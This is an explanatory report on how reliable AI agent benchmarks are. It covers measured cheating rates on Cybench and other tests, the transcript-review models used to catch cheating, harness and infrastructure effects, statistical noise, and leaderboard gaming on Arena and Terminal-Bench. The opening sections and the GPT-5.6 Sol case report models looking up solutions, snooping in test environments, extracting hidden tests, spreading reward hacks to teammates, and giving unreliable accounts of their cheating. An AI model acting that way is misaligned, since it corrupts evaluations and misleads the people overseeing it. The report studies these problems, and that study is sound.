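At least three groups have looked for cheating on Cybench, and they reported rates of 0.3%, 3.4% and 37.1%. The highest comes from *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), which ran 22 models on 23 of the benchmark's challenges.

The gap arises partly because CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all runs, while the other two figures are shares of successful runs. If only a fifth of CAISI's runs had succeeded, the same cases would make up 1.5% of the successes. The agents also had different opportunities to find solutions. Kouremetis and colleagues gave theirs a web search tool and, in the condition that produced the 37.1%, did not forbid them to use it to find solutions.

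Their definition was also wider, counting any search that named the competition or asked for a solution, even if it found nothing. If a model's search failed and it then solved the challenge by itself, the result would still count as a "cheated pass", so the 37.1% is not the share of passes that depended on cheating.

| Study | What it counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Cheating that led to a pass | All runs, by benchmark and type | 0.1–4.8% |
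| Stein and colleagues | Passes with cheating | 464 successful Cybench runs | 3.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Passes with any sign of cheating | 210 successful Cybench runs | 37.1% |
| AISI | Attempts | Runs on its own hacking challenges | 7.8–14.1%, by model |
| Phan and colleagues | Mostly attempts to use a planted opportunity | Average of ten categories | 11.2–77.9%, by model |
| Gray Swan | Cheating, including harm to others' work | Average of 25 scenarios | 0.8–62.8%, by model |

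The choice of tasks can matter more than the choice of model. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a 2025 METR study that found cheating in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and in over 30% of runs on research engineering tasks. The harness also matters. When Phan and colleagues moved Muse Spark 1.3 from Meta's own harness to a general one, the model's average rate on nine of the categories rose from 41.6% to 96.6%.

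Agents also copy each other's cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran teams of agents that shared a record of their work. When Vaid told them that anything passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

Instructions also have a large effect on how often models cheat. Kouremetis and colleagues tried a plain rule against looking up solutions, then a sterner one that listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The share of runs with a cheating attempt fell from 33.0% with no rule to 18.6% with the plain rule and 8.5% with the stern one. Searches for published solutions became much rarer, but snooping in the test environment did not, and seven models that had never snooped before began to. Claude Opus 4.8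 went from the highest rate, 65%, to zero. An evaluator who uses a strict prompt will therefore report far less cheating than one who tests the same models with no rule.

Comparing models within one test is safer, but the results may not hold on another test. Three models appear in both CheatBench and Gray Swan's tracker. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate of the three on both, at 11.2% and 4.1%. Grok 4.7 did slightly worse than Gemini 3.8 Flash on CheatBench (78% against 75%) but better on Gray Swan's test, where InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports a rate of 50.9% for Grok. Opus 5.5 seems to cheat less than the other two, but it is unclear by how much, or which of those two is worse.

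### How models review transcripts

Evaluators produce far more transcripts than people can read, so most of these studies relied on other models for the first reading. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which three models read each transcript, along with the run's score, information about the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. The list gives examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating and has an "other" category for anything new. Each model cites the relevant messages, explains its verdict and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI kept the cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people then checked every case of successful cheating.

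Those human checks remove false alarms but can't recover cases that the reviewing models missed, which is the main reason CAISI and AISI call their figures lower bounds. If the models catch 80% of real cases and people remove every false alarm, a reported rate of 10% means a true rate of 12.5%. AISI estimated its own miss rate from cheating that people had already found, but the cases nobody has found are probably harder to spot.

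Kouremetis and colleagues noticed that their judging model overlooked cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and their average transcript had about 111. They added a simple program that searches for commands and queries that suggest cheating. It raises many false alarms, because on a hacking challenge the command that reads a secret file may be part of a legitimate attack. The judge therefore re-examined each case where it and the program disagreed, and a person decided those that remained unresolved.

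Other cases of cheating are noticeable only when someone compares similar runs. Meerkat groups related transcripts, then has an agent search the groups for suspicious patterns. In tests on coding tasks with known cases of cheating, this worked somewhat better than judging each transcript alone.

AISI found that models gave unreliable answers when asked whether they had cheated. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and even when they admitted the action, they often called it permitted. Their visible reasoning was not much more useful for detecting cheating. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and in 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases the reasoning gave no sign of anything forbidden.

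Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by designing tasks in which cheating is easy to detect. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, adds loopholes to Terminal-Bench tasks and uses a program to detect when an agent exploits them. The earlier ImpossibleBench has tests that contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by violating the instructions. However, planted loopholes don't show whether agents exploit other loopholes, and Phan and colleagues object that an agent may openly repair the contradictory tests, which is hardly cheating. Some evaluators are also sharing methods. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint guide with AISI and others, and a free review tool called Inspect Scout.

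### Is a cheated run a failure?

In June 2026, the choice of how to score invalid passes changed one model's result by a factor of more than twenty. METR (2026) was estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In some runs, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. On another task, it obtained hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

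| Treatment of cheated runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

An invented example shows how the numbers can differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten very long tasks, solves four honestly, fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is 40% if the cheats count as failures, 80% if they count as successes, and 67% (four out of six) if the evaluator leaves them out. The first figure puts tasks of this length beyond the model's 50% horizon, and the other two put them within it. Leaving out the cheats assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. For GPT-5.6 Sol, doing so also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to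 the estimate.

Counting cheats as failures is a fair rule for a competition because it gives nobody a reason to cheat, but it can greatly underestimate ability. When Kouremetis and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 no rule against cheating, it passed ten challenges, only two of them cleanly, and they describe its score as inflated fivefold. But with a plain rule against cheating, the same model solved nine challenges cleanly, so it had been capable of far more than two. Across all the models, the average share of challenges solved cleanly rose from 26% to 36% under that rule, so models had evidently been cheating on some challenges they could have solved. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again, as Cursor did with its strict harness.

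METR considers none of its three figures a robust measurement. It instead concluded from the long-term trend, and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result.

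## How much of a score comes from the setup and from chance?

Even if the grader makes no mistakes and the agent doesn't cheat, the same model can score 63% in one harness and nearly 100% in another. Its score can also rise or fall by several points when the evaluator reruns the test.

### What an evaluation platform does

Running 89 tasks five times each means starting 445 environments. Evaluators manage these runs with a program called an *evaluation platform*. For each run, the platform starts a fresh environment from a saved image, passes the instruction to the harness, enforces the limits on time or text, and records the transcript. When the agent stops, the platform runs the grader, stores the result and deletes the environment.

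AISI created Inspect, a general toolkit that evaluators use to build their own tests. Epoch AI uses it for SWE-bench Verified, with its own simple harness and an add-on that can instead run products such as Claude Code and Codex.

The Terminal-Bench team's platform, Harbor, is more standardized. Each task is packaged in a fixed format that includes its resource limits. According to Terminal-Bench, one command runs a numbered version of the benchmark, and an online hub stores the results. Converting other benchmarks to a shared format can introduce faults. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) checked 34 tasks from a Harbor collection in development and found that one shared grader ran the agent's program twice.

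The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is both a platform and a published comparison. According to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, it runs the same models in several harnesses. Inspect suits people who are building a test, Harbor suits people who want to run an existing test the same way others do, and HAL suits people who want to compare harnesses without running anything themselves.

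Evaluators must also decide how to count runs that break for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a crashed environment or a lost connection to the model. In an analysis of Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues excluded about 27% of the runs for such reasons. Counting that many broken runs as failures would lower an agent's score from 80% to 58%.

### The same model in another harness

Buchanan and colleagues ran OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in two harnesses, Codex (OpenAI's own coding product) and Terminus-2 (the benchmark's plain default). GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower in Terminus-2 than in Codex. The largest drop they reported was 29.9 points, for GPT-5.4 mini.

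Raising the time limits to as much as 32 times the normal ones mostly closed the gap for GPT-5.4 and shrank the gap for GPT-5.4 mini to about 5 points. The models could do most of the same work in Terminus-2, but more slowly.

Task authors originally set Terminal-Bench's time limits based on their own use of resources, and more than half of all failed runs ended because time ran out. Speed is reasonable to measure, since a slower agent is worse for someone waiting for the result, but the limits weren't chosen for that purpose. Terminal-Bench 4.0 now allows eight hours for every task, and leading models rarely reach the limit.

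In a case from September 2026, the harness handled nearly all of the task. ComtradeBench asks an agent to collect trade records from a deliberately unreliable data service. The agent has to retry failed requests, fetch every page, remove duplicates and totals, and submit what remains. The standard harness did all of this automatically. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

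*The Double Measurement Confound* describes two repairs. The researchers gave the decisions about the data back to the model, and they made the grader check the submitted records against the true ones. In tests on seven models, either repair alone left the scores uninformative. With both repairs, scores across the full set of eight models ranged from 0.974 out of 1 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. The zeros are hard to interpret because the new setup also requires the model to write out the whole set of records. A weak model could make sensible decisions about the data and still fail at that.

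The paper also reports a milder effect on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, where switching among the four built-in harnesses changed the same model's score by up to 27 points and altered the ranking of models. Buchanan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, on average, the choice of model matters more than the choice of harness. That average may not hold for the two or three particular agents a buyer is usually choosing between.

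### The two ARC-AGI-3 setups

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The official harness was minimal so that every model would face the same conditions.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that this harness handicapped the company's models. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at each move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on *compaction*, which summarizes old messages instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

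The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores probably come from different games. In the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official leaderboard, so the leaderboard games seem to be harder.

ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, now tests models in two harnesses. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The "provider adapter" also preserves its private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs for six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

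| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness (rounded) | Cost, provider adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The effort level matters a great deal in the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. In the standard harness, the model did worse at low effort than with no reasoning, possibly because a model with its reasoning turned off writes more of its plan into the notes, which the harness keeps. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% in the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

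The adapter contains no knowledge of the games and only lets the model keep its own thoughts, so The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far in dismissing the high score because of the gap. The complaint about reporting is fairer, because the sentence that gives the 99.9% in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, doesn't mention the harness. Anyone who compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% would see a gain of 92 points, but the gain in the standard harness was about 55.

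### Memory and other infrastructure

The computer that hosts the environment can also change a score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings. The strictest setting gave each environment exactly the memory and processing power the task specified and stopped it as soon as it exceeded that allocation, while the loosest had no cap.

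The agent scored 6 points higher with uncapped resources than under the strictest limit. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of runs, but the score barely changed because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, while the score rose by almost 4 because the agent could use methods that the tighter limits had made impossible.

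One task requires building a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some AI models start by installing a large set of data-science software, and under a tight memory limit, the environment runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch, which uses much less memory. A tight limit favors the second approach, while both can succeed under a loose one, so the limit affects which AI model looks better.

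On 227 SWE-bench tasks, which need less memory, providing five times as much raised scores by only 1.5 points. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction across its own models but hasn't rigorously tested others. It also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, though it didn't measure this. It advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented and match.

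Benchmark builders can reduce the problem by specifying both the memory each environment is guaranteed and a higher limit at which the system stops the environment. Anthropic suggests setting the two levels so that scores at each don't differ by more than chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, an upper limit of three times the specified amount met this criterion.

### How much is chance?

Scores vary even when the evaluator changes nothing. *LemonHarness Technical Report* (2026) lists three runs of GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in the same harness, all within four days. The agent solved 84 (94.4%), 82 (92.1%) and 79 (88.8%) of the 89 tasks.

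For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. With one run per task, the score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next token, didn't remove the variation. Many papers report improvements of 2–3 points from a single run per task, and some of those improvements may be due to chance.

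The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty, because another 89 equally suitable tasks would have given a different score. If an agent solves a share *p* of *N* tasks, with one run each, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

For a score of 80% on 89 tasks, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.16/89) = 0.083, or about 8 points either way. For the same score on 500 tasks, it is 3.5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

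Repeated runs help, but only up to a point. Imagine an agent that always solves 60% of the tasks and solves each of the others half the time. Its average is 80%. The 0.16 in the calculation then splits into 0.06 for differences between tasks and 0.10 for luck within them, and running every task *n* times shrinks only the second part:

margin = 1.96 × √((0.06 + 0.10/*n*)/89)

One run per task gives a margin of ±8.3 points, and five runs give ±5.9. Even a thousand runs would leave ±5.1, because the benchmark would still have only 89 tasks. If the claim is only about these tasks, the 0.06 variance between tasks no longer counts, and five runs give ±2.9. A claim that one agent is better at command-line work therefore needs a wider margin than a claim that it is better on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

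On the SWE-bench Pro leaderboard, Deng and colleagues give a margin of error for each score. GPT-5.4 scores 59.1% ± 3.56, and that margin is what the standard formula for a 95% confidence interval gives for 731 tasks. One model outranks another only if their intervals don't overlap, so Muse Spark 1.1 (61.5% ± 3.10), GPT-5.4 and the older Muse Spark (55.0% ± 3.60) tie for first place.

This rule is too cautious. The margin on the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For the two Muse Spark models, that is √(3.10² + 3.60²), or about 4.8 points, which is less than the 6.5-point gap between them. Comparing them task by task would usually narrow the margin further, since both models attempted the same tasks and tend to fail the same ones.

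None of these margins accounts for differences in setup. Using different harnesses or machines can make two scores differ by more than chance would explain, so the gap may be weak evidence of a difference between the models.

### Succeeding once or every time

Evaluators who run each task several times can report more than an average. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all of them do. If an agent succeeded in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimates are

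pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. Suppose an agent succeeded in 7 of 10 runs at a task and *k* is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three runs. All three runs are failures in one of them, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%. All three are successes in 35 of them, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%. The benchmark's overall figure is the average over its tasks.

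Pass@k is useful when somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. A programmer with a reliable test suite can run an agent three times and keep the patch that works. An airline can't give a customer three different answers and let them pick, so τ-bench reports pass^k.

Pass@3 and pass^3 also distinguish between agents with the same average score. If one agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 50%. If another solves every task half the time, its pass@3 is 87.5% and its pass^3 is 12.5%. The second agent is more promising for a researcher looking for a single breakthrough, but much worse for routine work without supervision.

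A model's lowest score can also be informative. On the repaired ComtradeBench, GPT-4o had the fifth-best average of eight models, but its lowest score was zero. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787.

### A common harness or the best one?

Using the same harness for every model can favor some models over others. Deleting private reasoning does more damage to a model trained to rely on it, as does a short time limit to a model that works slowly in that harness. ARC Prize argues that its standard setup leaves the model as the only difference, and that a future general AI ought to be able to cope with it.

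Testing each model in its best harness comes closer to what customers use. Epoch AI considers products such as Claude Code necessary to measure the most that current AI can do, but notes that they make results harder to reproduce. Evaluators also have to decide how much help from a harness is fair. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet responded to OpenAI's results by ruling out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, even if they differ between companies, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

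That rule works well for OpenAI's two settings but is harder to apply to a more elaborate harness. For example, Strands Agents built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with the model's official score of 30.16%. A harness can be a general product and still contain instructions that happen to help with puzzle games, so someone has to read its prompts and code to check.

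Changing the tasks to suit one harness is a worse solution. Buchanan and colleagues describe how the company Z.ai adapted the environments in Terminal-Bench 2.0 to Claude Code. Some changes fixed real faults, such as a missing package that crashed the agent, and the environment changes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. But Z.ai also added a note to five tasks telling the agent that it can't read images directly, which is false for many models and could steer them away from the easiest solution.

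Whether to test finished products or to test models in the same harness depends on the decision. A company choosing a coding assistant should compare finished products, while a researcher tracking progress between models needs a harness that stays the same. In a safety test, a weak harness can dangerously understate what a model can do, because users will find a better one. Where money allows, it is best to publish both scores, as ARC Prize does. The gap between them shows how much the setup matters for that model.

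### What a score report must state

A score is much easier to interpret if its publisher states the following:

| Item | Example of enough detail | Source of example |
|---|---|---|
| Version and tasks | SWE-bench Verified, 484 of 500 tasks, one with an amended list of tests | Epoch AI |
| Harness | A simple loop with one action per turn, with the full prompt public | Epoch AI |
| Tools and access | A command line and two file-editing tools, with no network | Epoch AI |
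| Text budget | 2 million new tokens per task, plus 20 million reread from storage | Epoch AI |
| Time limit | 8 hours per task | Terminal-Bench |
| Number of runs | Three runs, solving 84, 82 and 79 of 89 tasks | *LemonHarness Technical Report* |
| Cost | $26,098 for a score of 62.7% | ARC Prize |

The report should also state the model's effort setting, how the system enforced memory limits, and whether broken or timed-out runs counted as failures. It should list cost separately, because price per token can be misleading when models use different numbers of tokens. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

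Leaving out a few tasks is usually harmless if readers know about it. Epoch AI omits 16 SWE-bench Verified tasks that don't run reliably on its machines, which could change a score by at most 3.2 points and probably changes it far less. Changing the harness matters more. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly. Epoch AI gave the setup a new version number, retested key models and removed the older results from its default graph.

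## How do leaderboards shape what is submitted and reported?

Companies can advertise a first-place finish on a public leaderboard, so they have a reason to choose carefully what they submit. Some leaderboards rank models by votes from people who type a request and pick the better of two unnamed models' answers. A company can enter many versions of a model on these leaderboards and publish only the one that did best. Other leaderboards, such as those for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, rank agents by the share of tasks they solve. Submitters often run these tests themselves and could give their agent the answers.

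### From votes to ratings

The best-known voting leaderboards belong to Arena, which started in 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley. It was first called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. By June 2026, people had voted more than 10 million times, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

Counting wins would be unfair, because a model that met weak opponents would win more often. Arena instead uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each model a rating and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two ratings:

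chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a predicted 50% chance of winning a vote, and a 400-point lead raises the higher-rated model's chance to 10/11, or 91%. A program searches for the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable. Two models' ratings can be compared even if the models never meet, as long as shared opponents link them.

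In the first week of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the text leaderboard with 1507 points and Kimi K3 was twelfth with 1489, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). An 18-point gap means that voters would prefer the top model to the twelfth in about 53 of 100 comparisons (1/(1 + 10^(−18/400)) = 52.6%). The runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1505 points and was effectively tied with the leader, since the margins of error were 4 to 5 points.

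When the gaps are this small, very few votes can change the order. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) finds that removing a handful can change the top places, including on leaderboards for vision, web design and search. It also cites an experiment in which a few hundred rigged votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top rankings on Chatbot Arena.

### Twenty-seven versions of Llama 4

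A March 2024 policy from LMSYS, which then ran Chatbot Arena, limited the leaderboard to models that other people could use (LMSYS, 2024). But companies could also test unreleased models on the platform under code names, and the scores of any they didn't release stayed private.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied how companies tested private model variants. Its data covered about 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 developers, between January 2024 and April 2025. In early 2025, before the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and 16 more on the vision leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. The study found no private variants from academic labs.

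Meta then made one model public, and it entered the leaderboard in second place. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports this without naming the company. The listed model was different from the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the listed version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then also added the downloadable version.

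Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard and had complained that those models appeared too rarely. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of the paper's claims but not the count of 27.

LMArena rejects the charge that private testing was an unstated policy for favoured companies. It says that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as LMArena's system could handle. It also says that it had helped Cohere test nine models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But LMArena promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that everyone could test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy did not state this explicitly. Cohere's researchers learned of the practice by asking the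 organisers, and smaller labs that never asked may not have known about it.

### The luckiest of ten

Testing several variants raises a company's best score even if the variants are all equally good. Suppose a company enters ten identical models and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. Each rating has a 93.3% chance of being less than 15 points too high, so the chance that all ten are is 0.933¹⁰, or 50%. Half the time, then, the highest rating is more than 15 points too high. On average, it is 15.4 points too high.

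More generally, the expected excess is the standard error times a number that grows slowly with the number of variants:

| Variants tested | Multiplier | Excess with a standard error of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points |

A 15-point excess would have covered most of the distance between twelfth place and first in September 2026.

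Real variants differ, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If the variants' true ratings also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten will score about 22 points above the average variant. About 11 of those points are real and the rest are luck. LMArena defends the real part, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable, but "best" here means the model that Arena's voters like most, which can be far from the model a company releases, as it was with the customised Llama 4.

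The two sides disagree widely about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it but report inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objects that the simulation's numbers depend on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants after 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

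As a rough check, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that one rating point changes the chance of winning between evenly matched models by about 0.14 percentage points. After 3,000 votes, the standard error of a model's win rate is 0.9 percentage points, or about 6 rating points. The best of 50 identical models would therefore be overrated by about 14 points, which is close to LMArena's figure. A gain of 100 points from picking the best of ten variants would require their ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, so the variants would have to really differ.

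Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the real leaderboard. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of a small vision model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the difference is noise because the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. LMArena is right, since two identical models measured that precisely would differ by about 12 points on average. But a company that can publish the higher of two scores exploits this noise. In a second test, two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

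### Who gets the votes

A company whose models appear more often on Arena collects more of the requests people type there, which it can train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%. On their busiest days, single models from these companies appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while no model from the startup Reka appeared in more than 3.3%. LMArena says that it shows the best models more often to make the site better for users, and that the largest companies tend to have several of them.

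LMArena also objected to the claim that open models had received only 8.8% of the data, and put their share at 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the two sides define "open" differently. The paper gives about 9% for fully open-source models and another 30% for models whose weights anyone can download but which are otherwise closed, for a total of 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures with different shares of Arena conversations. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for other tasks. LMArena points out that a model, not people, judges ArenaHard. The researchers note that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. That correlation shows that better models do better on both, but not that training for one raises scores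 on the other by as much. The experiment is good evidence that models can learn the style of Arena's requests, but weak evidence about how much this raises their Arena ratings.

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models, 64% of them open, had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although the official list of retired models had only 47. The ratings rely on chains of shared opponents, so they become less reliable if removals break these chains or leave fewer of them.

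### What Arena has changed

By October 2026, Arena had acted on some of the paper's five recommendations:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | No. Arena gives private results only to the developer, which can withdraw a variant during testing |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No. Developers may test several, if Arena has capacity |
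| Remove equal shares of closed and open models | No such rule |
| Sample models according to how uncertain their ratings are | Partly. Sampling is "typically uniform", with adjustments, and rare pairings count for more in the ratings |
| List all removed models | Yes, since June 2025 |

Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, labels scores that may reflect luck. If a company tested a model privately before release, Arena marks the model's score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. This is stricter in some respects than LMArena's first version of the rule, which applied only when a company had tested more than ten variants. But the first version specified 2,000 new votes, and the current one specifies no number. Arena has also lowered its usual minimum for listing a model from 3,000 votes to 1,000.

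With 1,000 votes, the standard error is about 11 points, so the best of ten identical variants would score about 17 points too high. If the old votes still count, 2,000 new ones would cut the excess to about 6 points. The label therefore helps readers who wait for the new votes, but it helps less on launch day, when a company is most likely to advertise its rank.

Arena has also tightened its rules to prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 episode. A company that wants a score listed before its model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the model if the two differ.

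Giving more weight to rare pairings stops unequal exposure from skewing the ratings, but a developer still gets more data when its model appears more often. An earlier version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), cited extra sampling of new and leading models as an example of an adjustment. The later version gives no example, so readers know less about who benefits.

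Many of the other changes in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* concern faulty votes. Since 2025, filters have removed repeated requests, votes from people with abnormal voting patterns, and conversations in which a user tried to find out which model was answering. In May 2026 Arena began correcting for a bias towards the answer on the left in comparisons that interrupt an ordinary chat. On the vision leaderboard, it had to discard requests to create images, because the models there could only read images. On the video leaderboards, other people could vote on the results of a user's request until March 2026, when Arena limited voting to the user who made the request.

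Arena's ranking of agents, launched in June 2026, depends less on votes and more on what happens during a session, such as whether the user downloads the resulting file. These signals can mislead too. One was meant to show how well an agent responds to correction, but until September it counted only whether the agent fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so an agent that made no mistakes received no credit. Arena changed this signal, and two weeks later it changed another with a similar fault, which moved many models in the ranking.

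Arena now has a large commercial interest in good relations with the companies it ranks. Constantin reports that by June 2026 it was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year by selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Private testing has become part of what its customers value, though none of this shows that any ranking is biased.

### Agents that came with the answers

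Terminal-Bench ranks combinations of a model and a harness, and outside developers can submit results. In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs' agent OB-1 appeared to take first place, but it had run with a 30-minute limit on every task, which was longer than the official limit on 75 of the 80 tasks. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) treats this as an honest mistake. The organisers removed the score, and OB-1 regained first place after OpenBlock resubmitted its results with the correct limits.

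In March 2026 OB-1 ranked first again, this time on Terminal-Bench 2.0. In *How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench*, Monk Z (2026) describes unpacking a published copy of the agent and finding recorded solutions to 48 of the 89 tasks. Monk Z works on a rival agent, but the organisers confirmed that OB-1 contained hidden solutions. They removed it, and OpenBlock apologised publicly.

In one of two more cases that Terminal-Bench describes, the company QuantFlow uploaded each task's tests along with its agent, Pilot, so the agent could have read how the grader would check its work. QuantFlow said the tests were left over from its own testing software and had been included by accident. The organisers removed the entry and invited the company to resubmit.

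The third agent, ForgeCode, begins each task by writing a file of notes for itself. In several runs, those notes included a solution from the internet. Stein and colleagues used their tool Meerkat to search 364 of ForgeCode's transcripts when it was in first place, at 81.8%, and found the exact graded answers in the notes for two tasks. They then replaced the result of every run that mentioned the notes with that of the next-best entry using the same model. This lowered ForgeCode's score to 71.7%, which would have put it fourteenth. The effect of the leaked answers is probably smaller, because the replaced runs include some in which the notes may have been harmless.

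It's less clear who was to blame. Stein and colleagues call it cheating by the developer, while the organisers say the agent itself downloaded the solutions. In one transcript, the notes include a particular wrong answer that had caused an earlier run to fail, along with the expected answer. That looks like information from a graded attempt, though the agent could have found a record of one online. Stein and colleagues had only the transcripts, not the original files, so they couldn't settle the question.

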